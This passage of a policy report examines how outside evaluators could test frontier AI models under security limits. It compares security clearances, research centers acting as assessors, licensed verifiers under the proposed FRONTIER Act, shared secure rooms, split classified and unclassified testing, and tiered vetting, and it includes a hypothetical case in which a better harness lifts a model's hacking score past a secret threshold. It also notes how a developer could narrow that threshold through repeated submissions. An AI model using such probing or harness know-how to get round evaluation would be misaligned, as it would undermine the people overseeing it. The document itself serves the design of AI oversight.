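There are good reasons for the executive branch, rather than evaluators or judges, to decide who may see secrets. A president answers to voters and Congress, while an evaluator's director answers mainly to donors, owners or clients. If an evaluator leaked a classified hacking technique, the government would have to replace the technique and deal with the damage.

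Hostile governments try to recruit insiders. In August 2025 a jury in San Diego convicted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, of spying for China while he held a security clearance. A Chinese intelligence officer had contacted him on social media and paid him more than $12,000. The case shows why officials want to be able to cut off someone's access on suspicion alone.

Judges also see less of the evidence than officials do, because it may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and revealing it in court could expose the source. A judge who wrongly restored a spy's access might never find out, while an innocent person who loses a clearance has good reason to complain. Officials who err on the side of caution will therefore treat some people unjustly even without a political motive.

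Political revocations are also rare. The lists from January, March and August 2025 name roughly 100 people, or about one for every 40,000 of the roughly four million clearance holders. But this count leaves out Zaid's clients, Krebs's colleagues and the lawyers at the targeted firms. The risk is also much higher for people who publicly criticize the government, which evaluators may have to do as part of their job.

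The government's argument against court review is strongest when officials have assessed a particular person and judged the risk too high. It is much weaker when the president's own order gives a political reason, because a judge can recognize that without intelligence training. Secrets can also be protected without unlimited presidential discretion, since courts can examine secret evidence in private and Egan lets Congress authorize more review.

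### Capture by governments and by developers

An overseer is captured when its work is bent to serve the interests of a body it depends on. In a June 2026 commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the think tank's study of evaluators' access, argued that governments could capture AI developers. There is no common standard for how much access a government should get to a new model, so each developer has to negotiate alone. A company that has just received a supply-chain designation can hardly refuse a nominally voluntary request.

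Hurel thinks rewards matter as well as threats. Developers want defense contracts, and being close to the government could give them an advantage over competitors. She argues that an agreed, published standard would not remove the pressure but would make it easier for developers to resist it together.

The argument fits what happened to developers in June, when, soon after the export controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models. Hurel observes that some evaluators have begun to work more closely with national security bodies, but she does not claim that governments have captured them. Small evaluators could be easier to pressure than Anthropic, which could pay for two lawsuits at once, since an evaluator like Larkfield probably couldn't pay for one.

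The opposite danger is that evaluators become captured by the developers that admit and often pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence of how this can happen. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that the factories were within the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, had the auditors paid from a central fund and had others check their work. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories polluted less.

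Evidence about AI evaluators is thinner, and it differs from one danger to another.

| Danger | Cases involving AI evaluation | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punish an evaluator for its findings | None publicly known | Zaid, SentinelOne and the law firms |
| Evaluators lose access in a wider dispute | The June 2026 export controls cut off foreign testers | The order against Krebs reached his colleagues |
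| Officials delay or block a private evaluator's report | None publicly known | The reviews of Snepp's and Bolton's books |
| A developer hides an evaluator's evidence | Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on AI research | Not needed |
| An evaluator softens its findings to please a developer | None proved, and METR has openly disagreed with Anthropic | The pollution auditors in Gujarat |

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Few AI evaluators have had a clearance to lose, and one that softened a report would be unlikely to admit it. Officials have withheld other information about AI testing, including the entire framework for reviewing new models.

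If an evaluator needed a clearance as well as a developer's permission, either the government or the developer could end its work. The two would sometimes disagree, which might give the evaluator some room to be honest. But when a developer wanted to release a model and the government wanted to use it, an evaluator that found a serious danger would risk offending both.

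## How could more evaluators be admitted without weakening security?

The US government could admit more evaluators with little loss of security by requiring clearances only for tests that use classified data and basing other vetting on how much of a model an evaluator can access. Most testing would stay open to people who can't get a clearance, but evaluators would still need the developer's permission. A bill in Congress would give some evaluators a legal right of access, though it hasn't passed and barely mentions classified information.

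### Research centers as cleared assessors

The quickest way to bring outside experts into classified testing is to use people who already have clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the government's hacking benchmark. It criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The criticism would still apply if the director only set the standard, because outsiders can't see the standard or the results.

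Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. A center would assess a developer's model and report to cleared officials, who would still make the decision. FedRAMP, the program for checking cloud services, divides the work the same way. The paper suggests four centers: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one run by the nonprofit MITRE, and one run by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

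These centers have experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because of the limits on their outside work, they don't rely on developers' money and gain nothing if a model passes.

The same limits make them dependent on the government, which is the proposal's weakest point. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center works for the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor. The other three have sponsors in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. If a center annoyed its sponsor and lost work, it could not easily replace that work with commercial clients. The government could reduce this problem by choosing a center with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories.

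The design would also admit very few newcomers. Larkfield, the invented ten-person testing company, would have no better chance than it has now, unless a center hired one of its American researchers as a consultant. The Federation's paper acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but describes both as manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and secure premises. The centers would still have to fit their work into the government's 30-day review, and their best people may be busy with other projects.

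The second half of the proposal could help more organizations. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A regional power company, for example, could then check whether it qualified for early access to a model. Evaluators would benefit only if NIST counted testing as a qualifying function.

### Licensed verifiers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest AI developers to hire a government-licensed private verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO).

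The idea draws on "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government supervises the regulators and can take away their licenses. Regulators could also compete by being lenient, so the scheme depends on the government being able to recognize poor work.

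The Great American AI Act, an earlier and much broader draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is based on the same idea. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release on June 4. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long, and the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours. In July, its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

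According to a question-and-answer paper from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The shorter FRONTIER Act includes neither provision, although the money would be useful because someone in government would have to judge the quality of IVOs.

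#### Who would check what

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It creates two roles for outsiders, only one of which requires a license.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hire one | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
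| Main question | Did the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's other safety measures good enough? |
| Government license | No | Yes |
| Reports | Every year | At least every six months |
| Security rules the developer may impose | Limits on notes and copies, on-site review and confidentiality, including for national security | "Reasonable" rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

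A very large developer would need both. An IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems whenever its assessment reasonably required it. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. No current evaluator of American models, including METR at Anthropic, has such legal backing from the US government.

An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, with reasons for the redactions. Officials could read the whole report, challenge excessive redactions, and order a second assessment to check the first. These rules would partly solve the problem with METR's heavily redacted report on AI research at Anthropic. The public still could not obtain the full report through a freedom-of-information request,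 because the bill exempts it.

#### Independence and qualifications

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The rules would have to require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and to audit their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of that industry, but the bill has no similar requirement for independence from the government.

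The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. For compliance auditors, the bill bans financial interests in either direction and payment that depends on the result. It sets no such specific limits for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Assigning IVOs to developers, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would be safer, but the Under Secretary might lack the power to make that rule because the bill requires the developer to retain one.

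The bill requires an applicant to submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's technical qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The bill does not require a degree, a set number of years' experience or American citizenship, which leaves more room for experts with unusual backgrounds than the fixed experience requirements for CMMC assessors. However, applicants can't yet know what the Under Secretary will accept.

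An IVO may also hire small evaluators as specialists for parts of an assessment. These specialists appear not to need their own license, though the same duties would apply to them. Larkfield could therefore test hacking ability for a larger IVO, which would handle the rest of the paperwork.

The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits over disasters involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This would make insurance cheaper for a small firm, but it would also give IVOs one less reason to be careful.

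#### Security and classified material

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require IVOs or their staff to have clearances, and has no rules for how they handle classified material. It mentions classified information only in a provision allowing the Commerce Secretary to send Congress a classified annex about an emergency order. The Under Secretary must create a secure way to submit reports, and could perhaps add vetting under their power to make other necessary rules. Most day-to-day security would depend on what the developer required.

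This is a gap because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with nuclear and cyber weapons that isn't publicly available. An IVO without a clearance could check whether a developer had a sensible process for these risks but could not run the classified tests.

The bill would help evaluators by specifying that a developer doesn't "deploy" a model just by giving it to a third party primarily for evaluation. A similar definition in Executive Order 14409 would make clear that private testing could begin on the first day of the government's review.

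#### Losing a license

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departed from that plan, if its methods became obsolete or if it lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

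These grounds give an IVO more protection than a clearance holder has. The IVO could read them in advance, and administrative law usually gives license holders notice and a chance to fix a problem. A court could also review the decision without having to decide whether someone was fit to see secrets. But the bill doesn't set out an appeal for IVOs, although it describes one in detail for developers that receive an emergency order.

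The rule about risky models should discourage lenient verification, but it might also lead IVOs to list every conceivable problem so that nobody could accuse them of missing one.

#### The bill's weak points and its prospects

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to judge whether, say, faster drug research justified a small chance of mass deaths, a judgment few testers of AI models are trained to make. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the developer would make this calculation when deciding whether to release a high-risk model. The IVO could recommend changes, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, but it could not block a release itself.

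The requirement's start date is better designed than CMMC's. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the government has licensed one with capacity for a client. Licensing one such IVO would start that year for every developer, however, so the first could briefly have a monopoly. Congress would learn about such problems from yearly GAO reports on the number of IVOs, their capacity and barriers to entry. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these reports among the bill's main provisions.

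If the Under Secretary took all 180 days to write the rules and then immediately issued a license, the duty to hire an IVO would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. The first regular report could come six months later.

The bill is far from that point. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan listed no further action in early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month, with new language prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. The vote has apparently not happened. In mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described action before the midterm elections as very unlikely.

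If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI bill would also have to survive a possible presidential veto.

### Sponsoring small evaluators and sharing secure rooms

The government could also help small evaluators get clearances. The first obstacle would be the sponsorship rule, under which an agency can't sponsor a promising company only because it might become useful later.

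CAISI could avoid this problem with small standing contracts. Suppose it paid Larkfield to review one classified hacking test a year. Larkfield would then have a genuine need for a clearance, even between larger jobs. It could have two or three Americans cleared while the rest of its staff continued their unclassified work, instead of having ten people waiting idle.

Larkfield would also need somewhere to do the classified work. It could use a shared SCIF, a secure room that several organizations rent or borrow. Suppose such a room costs $600,000 a year to run and Larkfield needs it for six weeks. If Larkfield were the only user, it would pay $100,000 per week of use. If several evaluators filled 48 weeks between them, the cost would fall to $12,500 a week. Evaluators sharing a site could also afford full-time security staff, which a company of ten usually can't.

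Government agencies have tried versions of this, including the service provider's systems discussed at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting and the intelligence agencies' secure listings of companies and contracts. These efforts suggest that small firms can do classified work without building their own facilities, and that agencies can find more suppliers if they look. There is much less public evidence on whether they brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out.

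Sharing a room doesn't remove the need for a clearance. Larkfield's managers would still wait months for theirs, and the company would still have to address its French and Dutch ownership.

The agencies using a shared SCIF would have to agree on its rules and keep their projects apart. A spy who got a job there might also meet people from several evaluators.

The weakest point is that the sponsor can punish criticism by letting the contract lapse, and Larkfield could then lose its clearance too. Giving sponsorship to a body that doesn't buy or promote AI models would reduce this risk. So would contracts that last several years and end early only for published reasons.

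### Splitting the tests

A simpler approach would be to use cleared staff only for tests that need classified data and leave the rest to uncleared evaluators. NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic shows that this can succeed, since NNSA kept its secrets and Anthropic still got a working classifier.

For a new model, the split could work in four steps:

1. The developer gives both teams the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on or off.
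2. The cleared team runs the classified hacking and nuclear tests, while uncleared evaluators test everything else.
3. The uncleared team gives the cleared team its methods, and the cleared team reports back whatever it can.
4. The government publishes a short summary, and the evaluators publish their own findings.

The uncleared team can easily share information with the cleared one, but officials must approve anything the cleared team shares in return. If the uncleared team found a better harness, for example, the cleared team could use it on the secret tests the same week, but the uncleared team might never learn whether the harness had helped.

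The public summary is the weakest part of this design. Officials might make it too vague to be useful or leave out an embarrassing result. The government could limit this by publishing a fixed form before it tests any models, with fields for the dates of testing, the version tested, the number of attempts, the type of harness and whether the model passed the threshold. A cleared person from outside the testing agency could sign a statement that the summary was fair.

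Officials may worry that pass-or-fail results would reveal the secret threshold. Suppose a developer's own hacking test gives scores from 0 to 100 and tracks the government's test closely. Without a limit on submissions, the developer could use five well-chosen versions to narrow the threshold to a range of about 3 points (100/2⁵). But developers in the voluntary framework can already ask whether a model is covered, so this risk already exists, and the government could reduce it by limiting repeat requests. A public summary would mostly inform people who now have no access to the results.

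A split would also leave the developer in control of the uncleared half. The developer could admit the government's team, which it might not dare to refuse, and turn everyone else away.

### Vetting that depends on access

A single clearance requirement would treat someone who asks a model questions like someone who can copy its weights. The government and developers could instead agree on checks that become stricter with access. One possible version looks like this:

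| What the person can reach | Check on the person | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| A model with its normal safeguards (AL1) | Proof of identity and a confidentiality agreement | The evaluator's own secured computers |
| A version without safeguards, or permission to retrain a copy (AL1 or AL2) | A private background check | The developer's servers |
| Full access to internals and sensitive company records (AL3) | A deeper check, repeated regularly, with a second person's approval before anything leaves | The developer's office or computers it manages |
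| Classified data | A personnel clearance | A government site or an approved secure room |

The first two rows separate models with safeguards from those without because a version that answers every dangerous question needs more protection, even if the evaluator can only type prompts. A very capable hacking model might need the stricter check from the start.

Parts of this already exist in the UK institute's role-based vetting and the background checks in the EU's Code of Practice. For AL3, the US government could offer a background investigation that doesn't grant a clearance, like the one CMMC assessors undergo.

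This would keep far more of the talent pool. Larkfield's French co-founder could pass a private check and continue to design tests. It would also leave fewer people waiting for the strictest checks. In the earlier model of market entry, the market could support only two firms when all ten employees waited a year, but three if just two of the ten had to wait.

The main weakness of private checks is that their quality depends on the organizations running them. A foreign spy with a clean record could pass, and a developer could use vague doubts about someone's background to exclude a critic. A common published standard that every developer accepted would make it harder to exclude critics this way and save evaluators from repeating the same check. It would help less against spies, so technical limits would have to provide much of the protection.

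### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are rough judgments. They assume that developers don't become more willing to admit evaluators unless a law makes them.

| Design | Security | Cost of entry | Independence from developers | Independence from government | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs as assessors | High | Low for existing centers, very high for anyone else | High | Low | A few months, if the centers have staff to spare |
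| Licensed verifiers | Uncertain until the rules exist | Medium | Medium. They have a right of access, but developers choose them | Medium. The grounds for revocation are public | At least 18 months after a law passes |
| Sponsorship and shared SCIFs | High for classified data | Medium. Space costs less, but the wait remains | Medium. Government contracts replace some developer money | Low | Eight months or more for a new company |
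| Split tests | High for classified data, unchanged for weights | Low for uncleared evaluators | Low to medium | Medium. Evaluators can publish without the government, but can't check its summary | A few months |
| Vetting by access | Medium to high, depending on technical limits | Low to medium | Low. Developers still decide who enters | High with private checks, lower with government ones | Several months to agree on a standard |

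Each design has weaknesses, but several could work together. Split tests and vetting by access are the best starting point, because neither needs a new law and both keep non-citizens in the market. The FRONTIER Act would fill their biggest gap by requiring the largest developers to give a verifier access. FFRDCs could do the cleared half of a split test, preferably with a few sponsored small companies to challenge their methods.

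### One model, two routes

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model, Osprey, that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The government's secret threshold is a 50 percent success rate on its classified benchmark. The names and scores in this example are invented.

#### Through an FFRDC

The developer asks whether Osprey is a covered frontier model. A cleared research center gets the model and spends two weeks running the benchmark with a basic harness. Osprey succeeds on 35 percent of the tasks. The center reports this to the NSA. The director decides that Osprey is not covered, and the developer releases it.

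The center has kept the questions and the model safe. But its harness was poor, and a determined hacker would have got much more out of Osprey. An expert at the NSA might notice the mistake. If not, it is likely to go uncorrected, because people outside the government can't see the test and may not know it took place.

#### Through a split

The developer gives Osprey to the research center and Larkfield on the same day. Larkfield's staff, who have passed private background checks, use a version without safeguards. They run it on the developer's servers and can't download the weights. Their logins expire after the project, and there is a limit on how much computing they can use.

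Larkfield runs its own unclassified tests, and Osprey succeeds on 40 percent of them with a basic harness. The French co-founder then builds a harness that lets several copies of the model share findings, and the success rate rises to 65 percent. Larkfield sends the harness to the center, which checks the code and uses it to repeat the classified benchmark. Osprey now succeeds on 55 percent of the government's tasks, so the NSA director classes the model as covered.

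This takes about a week longer and exposes Osprey to one more organization. Larkfield could make a mistake, as METR and Irregular have. The project also depends on the developer being willing to admit Larkfield, and an export control like the one in June could shut out the co-founder halfway through.

The government's summary might say only that Osprey crossed the threshold after a second round of tests. Larkfield could publish more about its own tests, subject to the developer's redactions, but could not discuss the new harness until the developer had strengthened Osprey's safeguards.
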